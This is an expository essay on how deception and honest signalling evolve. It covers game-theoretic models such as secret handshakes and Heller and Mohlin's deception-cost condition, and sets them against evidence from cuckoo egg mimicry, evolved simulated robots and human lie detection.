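In ordinary game theory, players want the payoffs in the table. Models of the evolution of preferences separate what an agent wants from its *material payoff*, such as food, money or offspring. The agent's preferences determine what it does, and its material payoff determines how common its kind becomes. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed this method, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*, in 1992. They used a two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences, and found that a preference for reciprocity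 was stable (Alger and Weibull, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, 2018).

The cap game shows why. Suppose everyone cares only about material payoff, so everyone defects and gets 2. A few newcomers enjoy mutual cooperation so much that they value it at 7 instead of 4. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator (7, against 6 for exploiting it) and defect against a defector (2 against 0). Because all preferences are visible, the newcomers can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If they are a share *x* of the population, their average material payoff is 2 + 2*x* while the residents get 2, so the newcomers spread. Agents who enjoyed cooperating this much ended up with low material payoffs when they had to use up resources on a signal to prove it, but here they need no signal because others can see their preferences.

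Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya extended the idea in 2007 to every possible preference over the outcomes of a finite, symmetric two-player game. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable population must play efficiently, which the paper defines as playing a strategy such that no other would give everyone a higher material payoff if everyone used it. If preferences are hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In the cap game, a stable population therefore cannot play mutual defection when preferences are visible, and can play only mutual defection when they are hidden.

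Visibility can also reward untrustworthy agents, because an agent gains whenever what others see in it leads them to act in its favor. Alger and Weibull consider a game where two aggressive players lose 1 each, two peaceful ones get 2 each, and an aggressive player gets 4 from a peaceful one, who gets nothing. A self-interested agent does best to give way when it sees that its opponent is committed to aggression. Committed aggressors can therefore invade a self-interested population, and the two kinds balance when ten agents in thirteen are aggressors. In other games, visible altruism spreads if more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and visible spite spreads if it makes effort less worthwhile.

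The obvious objection is that the signs of a preference can evolve separately from the preference. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, argued that wherever visible preferences differ from material self-interest, selection favours agents who show those preferences but are in fact self-interested. He concluded that "all bets are off" once the signs can evolve as well, and called the study of such models an open problem.

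### Secret handshakes

Arthur Robson had already described part of what happens in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He imagined a mutant that sends a new signal, which doesn't reduce its payoff and which the rest of the population ignores. The mutant cooperates with anyone who sends the signal and defects against everyone else. Economists call this the *secret handshake*. In a population of defectors playing the cap game, these mutants get 2 from the defectors, like everyone else, and 4 from each other. Nobody can exploit them without knowing the signal, so they take over the population.

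Then a second mutant appears, a mimic that sends the signal but defects. If mimics make up a share *m* of the population and the rest are handshakers, mimics earn an average of 6(1 − *m*) + 2*m* and handshakers earn 4(1 − *m*). Mimics therefore earn 2 more however common they become. They replace the handshakers, and everyone's payoff returns to 2, but now everyone sends a signal that reveals nothing. A new signal can start the process again. Robson concluded that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma agents can reach the better outcome temporarily but cannot keep it.

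The outcome is different when nobody gains from betraying the handshake. Suppose two players get 2 each if both follow one convention, 1 each if both follow another, and nothing if they fail to match. Handshakers who use the better convention among themselves can invade a population stuck with the worse one. A mimic who sent their signal and then followed the old convention would get nothing from them, so the improvement lasts. The problem in the cap game is therefore that players are tempted to defect.

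Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the cycle when sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.1, handshakers do worse than defectors until they make up 5 percent of the population, so they need some luck to get started. Once everyone is defecting, agents who stop sending the signal do better by 0.1, so the signal disappears, after which it can work again.

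They found that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In the version published in 2001, they claim only that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. Cooperation can last even though mimics overrun handshakers quickly, because when mutations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time waiting for the next successful mutant. How long cooperation lasts therefore depends mostly on how soon a mimic happens to appear. In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It was generally more common when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection and when exploitation brought little extra. In some cases, though, a higher payoff for exploiting a cooperator led to more cooperation.

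### A model in which deception is a trait

In these cycles, a mimic either knows the handshake or doesn't. In Heller and Mohlin's (2019) *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, the ability to deceive evolves by degrees, together with preferences. An agent's type consists of its preferences and a *cognitive level* of 1, 2, 3 or more. Level *n* lowers the agent's material payoff by *k*ₙ, which is zero at level 1 and rises without limit as the level increases. This loss could represent the energy a larger brain uses, or the practical skills an agent neglects while it learns to manipulate others.

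Agents meet at random. When an agent at level *n* meets one at a lower level *n*′, it deceives the other with probability *q*(*n*, *n*′). It never deceives an agent at its own level or higher. A successful deceiver sees its victim's exact preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best action given that belief. A *deception equilibrium* is the pair of actions the deceiver likes best among those it can bring about this way. If neither agent is deceived, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game those preferences define.

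In this game, deceivers can exploit only agents who are capable of cooperating. If the victim likes cooperating with cooperators, the deceiver can convince it that cooperation is coming, take the cap it hands over, and keep both caps. But the deceiver can't persuade an agent that wants only material payoff to hand over its cap, because that agent prefers to defect whatever it believes about the other side.

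A *stable configuration* is a stable population together with a description of how its members treat each other. All the types present must do equally well on average, and no small group of newcomers can do better than the residents. Heller and Mohlin apply this test strictly. If residents and newcomers could behave towards each other in several ways, the residents must do at least as well as the newcomers in all of them.

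### Why only efficient outcomes can last

Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the highest total material payoff, before subtracting what they spend on sophistication. They prove that in almost any game, a stable population plays efficiently in every encounter, including those where one player deceives the other. The proof covers *generic* games, in which different outcomes have different payoffs and different totals. The cap game is generic, with payoffs of 0, 2, 4 and 6 and totals of 4, 6 and 8, so only universal cooperation can be stable.

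The proof begins with the secret handshake. Suppose agents at the highest level present do not cooperate with each other. A newcomer at that level could do better by treating everyone else as they do but cooperating with its own kind. The newcomer's preferences serve as the handshake, and nobody can fake them because nobody present has a higher level. Heller and Mohlin use a similar argument for types at lower levels, constructing a newcomer that is almost identical to the residents but willing to cooperate with its own kind. Cleverer agents can do no more harm to the newcomer than to the type it copies, so the newcomer does better than that type.

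Each type could still cooperate with its own kind while one exploits another. Suppose half the population are honest agents at level 1, and half are deceivers who always succeed, cooperate with each other, and whose sophistication reduces their payoff by 3. The deceivers average (4 + 6)/2 − 3 = 2, and the honest agents average (4 + 0)/2 = 2. This balance is unstable. If deceivers rise to 60 percent, they average 1.8 and the honest agents 1.6, so deceivers become more common. If they fall to 40 percent, they average 2.2 and the honest agents 2.4, and the deceivers die out. The same happens whenever encounters between types have a lower total payoff than encounters within them, because whichever type becomes slightly more common meets its own kind more often.

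A population made up only of deceivers would not be stable either. With no one left to deceive, they would cooperate, and each would keep 1 after losing 3 to a skill it never uses. An agent at level 1 that always defects is guaranteed at least 2, so it would invade. In any stable population where everyone takes the same action, everyone is at level 1, because a simpler agent would take the same action and keep more of its payoff.

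This differs from Frank's model, in which mimics remained at a quarter of the population. The main reason is probably that Frank's cooperators choose their partners and inspect them more carefully when mimics become common. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents interact with whomever they meet, and a deceiver's chance of success depends only on the two agents' cognitive levels.

Some games have no stable population. If exploiting a cooperator brought 10 instead of 6, a pair's total payoff would be 10 under one-sided exploitation and only 8 under mutual cooperation. Two agents of the same type cannot both be the exploiter, so no population could play efficiently in every encounter. Heller and Mohlin point out that this problem disappears if chance first assigns roles, because everyone can then follow the same rule, exploiting in one role and giving way in the other, for an average payoff of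 5.

### How expensive deception has to be

Efficiency is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because a deceiver may still be able to invade a population of cooperators. Heller and Mohlin's other main result gives the exact condition. The *deviation gain* is what an agent gains by defecting when everyone else cooperates, here 6 − 4 = 2. The *effective cost of deception* is the lowest ratio, over all levels above 1, of the cost of a level to its chance of deceiving someone at level 1:

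*c* = min over *n* ≥ 2 of *k*ₙ / *q*(*n*, 1)

The efficient outcome is stable if and only if the deviation gain is no greater than *c*. The result also requires the game to have a *punishment action*, which keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever that player does. In the cap game, defection is a punishment action because a player facing a defector gets at most 2.

Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation survives if *k*, the payoff an agent loses by being able to deceive, is large enough relative to *q*, the chance that its deception works. They consider residents who cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and punish anyone else. A newcomer at level 1 gets at most 4 from them. A newcomer at a higher level gets 6 when it deceives a resident and at most 4 when it fails, so it averages at most 4 + 2*q* − *k*. This is no more than the residents' 4 if *k*/*q* is at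 least 2. Conversely, if *k*/*q* is below 2 at some level, a newcomer at that level can defect when its deception works and cooperate when it doesn't. It then averages 4 + 2*q* − *k*, which is more than 4, so it spreads.

Suppose there is only one level above the lowest, and it lowers an agent's payoff by 1.5. If agents at that level deceive naive agents half the time, the ratio is 3 and cooperation is stable, since a deceiver would average 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.5. If they succeed nine times in ten, with the same 1.5 reduction, the ratio is 1.67 and a deceiver averages 4.3, so cooperation is not stable.

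With several levels, the most dangerous deceiver may be neither the cheapest nor the most skilful.

| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving level 1 | Ratio | Average of a rare deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The effective cost is 2.5, so cooperation is stable. If level 3's success rate rose to 80%, its ratio would fall to 1.875 and cooperation would no longer be stable, even though the best deceivers had not improved.

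The condition includes the deceiver's gain of 2 over honest cooperation but not the victim's loss of 4. That gain is also how much more a signal of good intentions must reduce a deceiver's payoff than an honest agent's. A deceiver that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so the condition divides the payoff given up to make each attempt by the chance of success.

If the effective cost is below 2, the cap game has no stable population. Even universal defection is unstable, because handshakers can invade it. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between near-universal naive cooperation and less cooperative mixtures of levels, but they leave the analysis to future work.

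### Races that end with everyone poorer

Heller and Mohlin's main example of lasting deception is Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the winner gets 1, the loser loses 1 and a draw gives both players 0. The payoffs always sum to zero, so every outcome is efficient and a handshake can't increase the total. In this example, a level-2 agent always deceives a level-1 agent and wins. Being at level 2 reduces an agent's payoff by 1, and being at level 3 reduces it by more than 2. Agents at the same level play at random and, before these reductions, break even on average.

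Let *s* be the share at level 1. A level-1 agent loses to everyone at level 2, for an average of *s* − 1. A level-2 agent beats everyone at level 1, but the ability lowers its payoff by 1, so it also averages *s* − 1. If a tenth of the population is at level 1, everyone averages −0.9, whereas they would have averaged zero if everyone had stayed at level 1. Wins and losses cancel out, so this drop comes entirely from the payoff lost to sophistication. Moving to level 3 wouldn't help, because even winning every game would add only 1 to an agent's payoff, while the added sophistication would subtract more than 2.

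More levels can coexist if each step up reduces an agent's payoff by less. Suppose each level above the first reduces it by a further 0.8, and a higher level always beats a lower one. The population balances with one fifth at level 1, three fifths at level 2 and one fifth at level 3, and each level has an average payoff of −0.8. Level 4 would reduce the payoff by 2.4, which is more than the difference of 2 between always winning and always losing, so a race of this kind has a ceiling.

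Psychologists and biologists have proposed that human intelligence evolved through an arms race in which people competed to outwit each other, an idea called the *Machiavellian intelligence* hypothesis. Heller and Mohlin remark that in their model an arms race occurs only when the population is out of equilibrium or the game is non-generic, meaning that some payoffs are tied. In a game without ties, a stable population has only level-1 agents, so clever deceivers exist only while the population is still changing. A game with ties, like Rock-Paper-Scissors, can have a stable mix of levels, but changing the payoffs slightly to remove the ties eliminates that mix.

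The remark is weaker evidence against arms races than it may sound, because a population with no stable state could keep changing indefinitely, and the model does not predict how long any phase would last. Real agents also play many games at once. Heller and Mohlin think different levels of intelligence could persist because some of those games may have ties or no stable population.

A race can also stop partway up if agents care about whom they are dealing with as well as what each side does. Suppose level 2 costs 1 and deceives level 1 nine times in ten. The ratio of cost to success rate is 1.11, which is less than the deviation gain, so naive cooperators are not safe. Suppose also that level 3 costs 2.5 and deceives level 2 only half the time, and that no higher level is affordable. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs an extra 1.5, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 3, which is more than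 the deviation gain. A population at level 2 that cooperates only with its own type is then stable. Each agent gets 4 from cooperating but pays 1 for an ability it uses only to avoid being fooled, which leaves it with 3. An agent that saved the 1 by staying at level 1 would meet defection and get at most 2.

But preferences of this kind can also stabilise inefficient outcomes, because residents can punish strangers for being different. So whether stability requires efficiency depends on which preferences the model allows. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes a related criticism of earlier models that allowed too narrow a range of preferences for a secret handshake to arise.

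### How much depends on perfect sight

Heller and Mohlin use a single scale for deceiving and detecting. They argue that both depend on understanding other minds, and that one scale keeps the model manageable. But this means agents cannot become better detectors without also becoming better deceivers. Still, separating the two abilities would not obviously make cooperation safer. Suppose a cooperator could make itself immune to deception by giving up 0.3 of its payoff. Once every cooperator had done so and the deceivers had gone, a cooperator without the protection would get 4 while the others got 3.7. Unprotected cooperators would then spread until deception was worthwhile again. Fearon's detector similarly had trouble keeping up its checks after they stopped finding anyone.

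The model also makes deception extremely powerful. A victim will believe a promise of behaviour that no agent in the population has ever shown, and never learns to discount such promises. Heller and Mohlin reply that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough similar stories to learn from them. This assumption seems to make deceivers too powerful wherever victims share their experiences. But it also makes the stability of cooperation more convincing when the condition holds, and Heller and Mohlin expect populations that are stable against these deceivers to remain stable against weaker ones.

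The most important assumption is that when nobody is deceived, both sides see each other's preferences perfectly. Even two master deceivers at the same level therefore can't hide their preferences from each other. Heller and Mohlin call this assumption critical, and they test it by supposing that in these encounters each agent sees the other's preferences only with probability *p*.

The efficiency result still largely holds. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is still the only outcome that could be stable for any *p* above zero. But the condition that made it stable is no longer enough if *p* is even slightly below 1. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, these games have no stable population, however much deception reduces fitness.

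This is probably because stable cooperation requires residents to be completely intolerant of defection. If they accepted a partner who defected one time in twenty, a newcomer could defect that often and average 4.1. Intolerance is harmless when residents can read every partner, because they refuse only those they can see are unreliable. But when they cannot always read a partner and a few occasional defectors are around, any partner they fail to read might be one. Completely intolerant agents would then defect against all such partners, including each other.

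This limits what we can conclude from the threshold of 2. It is exact for agents who see each other perfectly whenever deception fails, but no known animal or person does. A population could still cooperate for a long time without being stable in Heller and Mohlin's strict sense. They suggest studying such cases with weaker definitions of stability or by following the population over time. The efficiency result is more reliable. When agents can read each other at least sometimes, newcomers who recognise and help their own kind can invade a population in which everyone defects.

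### Deceivers who believe themselves

A deceiver in this model knows it is deceiving and has to hide it. But the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that if others watch for signs of lying, selection should favour some self-deception, because agents cannot give away motives they are unaware of. William von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), adding that believing one's own story saves the mental effort of lying and that people may punish a sincere mistake less than a lie. In Heller and Mohlin's terms, self-deception would raise *q* and lower *k*, both of which reduce the effective cost of deception.

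But a deceiver gains only if it eventually defects, and an agent that sincerely believes it will hand over its cap may actually do so. If self-deception raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and the cost stays at 1.5, the agent must defect despite its belief more than five times in six to do better than an honest cooperator.

The proposal therefore works more easily for boasts than for promises. A fighter who overrates his strength benefits whenever a rival backs down, and never has to act against what he believes. A self-deceiver that makes a promise has to be wrong about its own future to gain from it, much like the agent that worried Parfit and MacIntosh.

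Critics doubt that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007) that it is a by-product of other features of the mind. Critics can also point out that people are poor at spotting ordinary lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If conscious liars are that safe, they have little to gain by fooling themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that most such experiments involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, so they may underestimate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. Self-deception also has a drawback that ordinary lying does not, because the agent acts on the false belief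 in other decisions too. For example, a fighter who overrates himself will sometimes pick a fight that he would have avoided if he had only been boasting.

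## Evidence from animals, evolved robots and people

Some birds, called *brood parasites*, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners, called *hosts*, to raise the chicks. A host that accepts a parasite's egg may lose its whole brood, so many hosts throw out eggs that look different from their own, and many parasites lay eggs that resemble the host's. The parasite is a mimic, and its egg is the signal. Because collectors have kept eggs for decades, biologists can compare parasite and host eggs from different dates, which is rarely possible with other deceivers.

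### Forgeries that never catch up

In southern Zambia, the cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of a small warbler, the tawny-flanked prinia. Each female prinia lays one type of egg all her life, but different females lay eggs with different markings and colours, ranging from white through blue and brick red to olive green. Cuckoo finch eggs vary too, but the parasites don't seek out nests with matching eggs, so they succeed only when an egg happens to resemble those already there.

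*Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) compared prinia and cuckoo finch eggs that a collector had gathered mostly in the 1970s and 1980s with eggs from the same area in 2007–2009. The study used 128 old and 304 recent prinia eggs, and 30 old and 58 recent cuckoo finch eggs, and measured their colours as a bird's eye would receive them. Egg colours had become more varied in both species. After a correction for sample size, recent eggs covered nearly four times as much of the range of colours birds can see. Olive prinia eggs had become more common, and cuckoo finch eggs had gone from mostly red to mostly blue.

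If mimics track their hosts, a parasite's egg should match host eggs from its own period better than host eggs from another. Old prinia eggs were much closer in colour to old cuckoo finch eggs than to recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs, but that difference was barely significant and usually disappeared when Spottiswoode and Stevens repeated the test with smaller samples. The two species' eggs also matched less well in the recent period than in the old one, so the hosts' eggs may have been changing faster than the parasites' eggs could follow.

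Markings changed in a similar way. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, measured the complexity of the patterns on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg whose complexity differs from their own. Complexity was about 16 percent higher in eggs laid after 2011 than in those laid before 2003, and the study detected no difference between the species in how fast it rose. Because both species' eggs had changed, the cuckoo finch eggs remained about as easy to distinguish by complexity. A statistical classifier using only that measure identified the species correctly for 72 percent of the old eggs and 70 percent of the recent ones. Myagkov and Orbell describe this kind of outcome as a standoff, in which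 both sides must keep investing to maintain their relative positions.

Complexity has so far only increased, but colour may go in cycles. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no eggs of average colour in either period, and they suggest that hosts and parasites have both moved away from the middle of the range. Once enough parasites have followed, a prinia that lays an average egg will be safe again, and the process can reverse. That is a reasonable guess, but data from two periods cannot distinguish a cycle from a steady spread. No prinia population is known to be free of parasites, so there is also no control for comparison.

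### Why a perfect copy can still fail

The African cuckoo mimics its host's eggs much better than the cuckoo finch does. Its eggs match the whole range of colours and markings found among its host, the fork-tailed drongo, and field workers sometimes failed to notice a cuckoo egg until it hatched. In 114 experiments for *When perfection isn't enough* (2023), Lund, Dixit and colleagues replaced an egg in a drongo's nest with one from another drongo, and used the results to model how different an egg must be before a drongo rejects it. When they paired cuckoo and drongo eggs at random 1,000 times, the model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 percent of the cuckoo eggs, so a cuckoo would have to lay about sixteen eggs for each one accepted.

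Cuckoo eggs mimic drongo eggs in general, but each drongo compares a suspicious egg with her own eggs, which have an individual pattern that biologists call a *signature*. However good the mimicry is, a single cuckoo egg can match only a few of the signatures in the population.

Signatures can also ease a trade-off that most detectors face. A host that rejects eggs over small differences catches more forgeries but also throws out more of its own eggs. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, studied another host of the cuckoo finch, the zitting cisticola, whose eggs come in six distinct kinds with few intermediates. In 90 experiments, cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different kind from their own, accepted 35 of 38 of the same kind, and threw out one of their own eggs only once. If the six kinds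 were equally common, a random forgery would pass one time in six. An estimated 15 percent of real cuckoo finch eggs get past cisticolas, which is close to that rate, compared with 35 percent for prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. The comparison covers only four host species, so something else about cisticolas could contribute to the difference.

Hosts can defend themselves against brood parasites by laying eggs that are harder to copy, as well as by getting better at spotting foreign eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three hosts of the cuckoo finch and found that the one with the most variable eggs was the worst at telling eggs apart, while the one with the least variable eggs was the best. The models of Fearon and of Heller and Mohlin leave out the first defence, because their honest agents cannot change what a mimic has to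 imitate.

### Hosts that let parasites in

Checking for deception carries risks even when the detector is good at it. A host bird may reject the wrong egg or break its own while removing a foreign one, so it should defend itself less when parasites are rare. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen in England did this as the common cuckoo declined. Cuckoos parasitised 24 percent of their nests in 1985 and 1 percent in 2012. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, tested the warblers with model cuckoos and model eggs. Over the period, the share of pairs that mobbed a cuckoo fell from 90 to 38 percent, and the share that rejected an egg unlike their own fell from 61 to 11 percent. Their response to other enemies did not change, so they had not become less defensive in general.

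Other hosts accept most foreign eggs even though parasites are common. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that hosts of the cuckoos with the best mimicry reject 60 to 100 percent of foreign eggs, while hosts of the poorer mimics reject at most 40 percent. Some hosts of the brown-headed cowbird reject fewer than 30 percent, although its eggs don't resemble theirs at all. One explanation is that these hosts met the parasite recently and have not yet evolved a defence, in which case their tolerance is temporary and an arms race has yet to start. The tolerance could last if the loss from rejecting their own eggs by mistake outweighs the broods they would save. Experience also affects rejection. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that among great reed warblers in Hungary, first-time breeders rarely rejected foreign eggs and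 older birds did so more often.

According to the *mafia hypothesis*, hosts might also accept an egg they recognise as foreign because the parasite will destroy their nest if they remove it. Better detection would not help a host in this position, since it already knows the egg is foreign. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, modelled hosts that adjust their behaviour to their own past encounters with parasites. In the model, retaliating parasites evolved, but their numbers kept rising and falling without reaching an equilibrium. Biologists have yet to follow a complete cycle in the wild.

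### Robots that evolved to hide their food

An agent can also deceive by withholding information that others would use. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) describe simulated robots that evolved to do this. Groups of ten robots searched a square arena three metres across that held a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot scored a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Robots could also flash a blue light that the others could see.

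Each robot's behaviour depended on 33 artificial genes, which were random at first. The top-scoring fifth of 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation, with some mutation and mixing of genes. Mitri and colleagues ran this for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

Even when the robots flashed at random, their light revealed where the food was. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, making it the brightest blue spot in the arena. When the researchers forced every robot to flash at random half the time, robots evolved to head towards blue light. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

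In the main experiment, the flashing could evolve as well. A 0-to-1 index of how reliably blue light indicated the food reached 0.12 in generation 16. It then fell sharply for about 30 generations as robots stopped flashing near the food, but it never fell to zero. In the last ten generations, about 61 percent of robots never flashed near the food, but 11 percent did so more than half the time, and robots were still slightly attracted to blue light.

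Robots did not stop flashing near food completely, because selection against flashing weakened as they flashed less. Flashing near food hurts a robot only if others respond. As the light became less informative, robots evolved to respond to it less, so flashing did less harm to the robots that still did it. Suppose mutation turns 1 percent of silent robots into flashers in each generation, and flashers leave 10 percent fewer offspring. Flashers then settle at 10 percent of the population. If the other robots respond half as much, so that flashers leave only 5 percent fewer offspring, flashers settle at 20 percent.

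Mitri and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Selection against flashing near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, although the correlation was weak and was significant in only 11 of the 20 runs. In another experiment, they cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, and robots then flashed near the food 8 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. If strong selection had been removing flashers as fast as mutation produced them, flashing should have nearly disappeared, so selection against the remaining flashing was probably very weak. The light was still at least as informative as before, because robots with fewer harmful mutations found the food more reliably and the crowd there grew.

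Mitri and colleagues call the result a stable equilibrium, and the averages stayed roughly constant for hundreds of generations. This stability is looser than Heller and Mohlin's, because a robot that never flashed near the food would still have done slightly better than one that did. Real populations may often keep some honest signals in this way, because hiding them brings so little benefit.

### How well people spot lies

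Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges and found that people distinguished lies from truths with an average accuracy of 54 percent. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide as they watched or listened. They correctly classified 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies.

Those experiments nearly always used equal numbers of lies and truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using the same data. The proportion of lies matters a great deal to anyone who acts on such judgments, because it affects how many accusations are correct. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, judges with these error rates would label 47 of the lies and 351 of the truths as lies. Only 12 percent of their accusations would be correct, compared with 10 percent if they picked statements at random.

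Practice doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Bond and DePaulo later looked for unusually talented individuals. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that the best scores were around 75 percent, no higher than the best scores guessing would have produced among so many people.

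*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes a common explanation for why people fail to detect lies, which is that they look for the wrong signs because they hold false stereotypes about how liars behave. The communication researcher Timothy Levine puts more weight on what people assume before they look for any signs. According to his *truth-default theory*, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and they return to believing if the suspicion doesn't grow strong enough. Since most statements are honest, this works well most of the time and saves the effort of checking, but it also means that lies usually succeed.

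Laboratory experiments partly suppress this default by asking people to look for lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people's accuracy then depends on whether the speakers look as honest as they are, since some liars seem sincere and some honest people seem shifty. Thinking harder helps when the content of a message gives useful evidence, and studying that content is more promising than studying the speaker's face.

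Being more suspicious does not make people better at detecting lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which trusting people believed more statements but were no less accurate overall. A more suspicious person catches more lies but also wrongly accuses more honest people, just as a prinia that rejected eggs more readily would reject more of her own.

### How well people predict cooperation

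Frank's argument about conscience depends on people being able to recognise cooperators, which is a different task from recognising false statements. In 1993 he and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can do this. They put 99 students who didn't know each other into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others in their group, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to appear cooperative. The students predicted each other's choices better than chance.

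*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and combines them with the original and two earlier replications. It measures accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which here is the odds that someone predicts cooperation when their partner cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it when their partner defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information.

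| Study | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 283 | 10–20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
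| All six studies | 1,368 | 10–30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

One replication failed completely, and the results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues point out that the failed replication used the largest groups, where each person had the least attention to give each of the others. They also excluded players who openly promised to defect, because everyone believed those players and including them would have made the predictions look better.

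People seem to be worse at predicting each other's choices when they don't know a game is coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students talked in groups of three and learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma only afterwards. They could not predict one another's choices better than chance. This is surprising if prediction depends on seeing through pretence, because nobody in these conversations had a reason to pretend. A likely explanation is that people who know about the game discuss their plans, which helps others predict their choices.

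### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

People seem much better at spotting defectors than at spotting lies, mostly because researchers report the two kinds of result differently. In Bond and DePaulo's averages, judges believed 61 percent of truths and 53 percent of lies, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.4. That falls within the interval of 1.34 to 3.57 for predicting cooperation, though near the bottom. The estimate for cooperation, an odds ratio of 2.19, corresponds to about 60 percent correct for someone who faces equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and recognises both equally well. The comparable figure for lies is roughly 54 percent, so the gap is about six percentage points and may be smaller.

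If the gap is real, differences between the tasks could explain it. Judges in most lie-detection experiments cannot ask questions, as von Hippel and Trivers objected, but the students could. The conversation may also have changed the students' choices. Two people who get on well may both decide to cooperate, and each can then predict the other's choice from how the conversation went, without detecting any deception.

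Gauthier's argument needs constrained agents in the cap game to recognise each other more than twice as often as they fall for an exploiter, and neither figure is high enough for that. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time about both types recognises 60 percent of constrained agents and falls for 40 percent of exploiters, a ratio of 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.19, an agent could get the ratio above 2 only by being so suspicious that it trusted fewer than one constrained agent in six. The players studied by Sparks and colleagues had the opposite tendency and predicted cooperation too often. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* reports an experiment in which outsiders judged 94 players from brief descriptions, photographs or videos, and predicted 59 percent cooperation when the true rate was 75 percent. Whether people trust too much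 or too little therefore seems to depend on the setting.

People who cooperate with strangers probably rely on more than their ability to judge who is trustworthy. They may well also care about their reputation, and Sparks and colleagues suspect that students at the same university never fully believe a game is a one-off. The experiments also did not let players refuse a partner they distrusted, and in Frank's model that option is what protects cooperators most.

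### What the models get right, and what redesign would change

The reed warblers fit Fearon's model best, since they relaxed their defences as cuckoos became too rare to justify the effort. The prinias fit Robson's secret handshake in one respect, since a new signal works until mimics acquire it. They don't fit Heller and Mohlin's single scale of sophistication, on which better detectors are also better deceivers, because a prinia can become very good at recognising eggs without ever laying one in another bird's nest. The birds also don't test the condition under which cooperation survives deception, because it applies to a single population in which any honest agent's descendants might become deceivers, and prinias and cuckoo finches are separate species.

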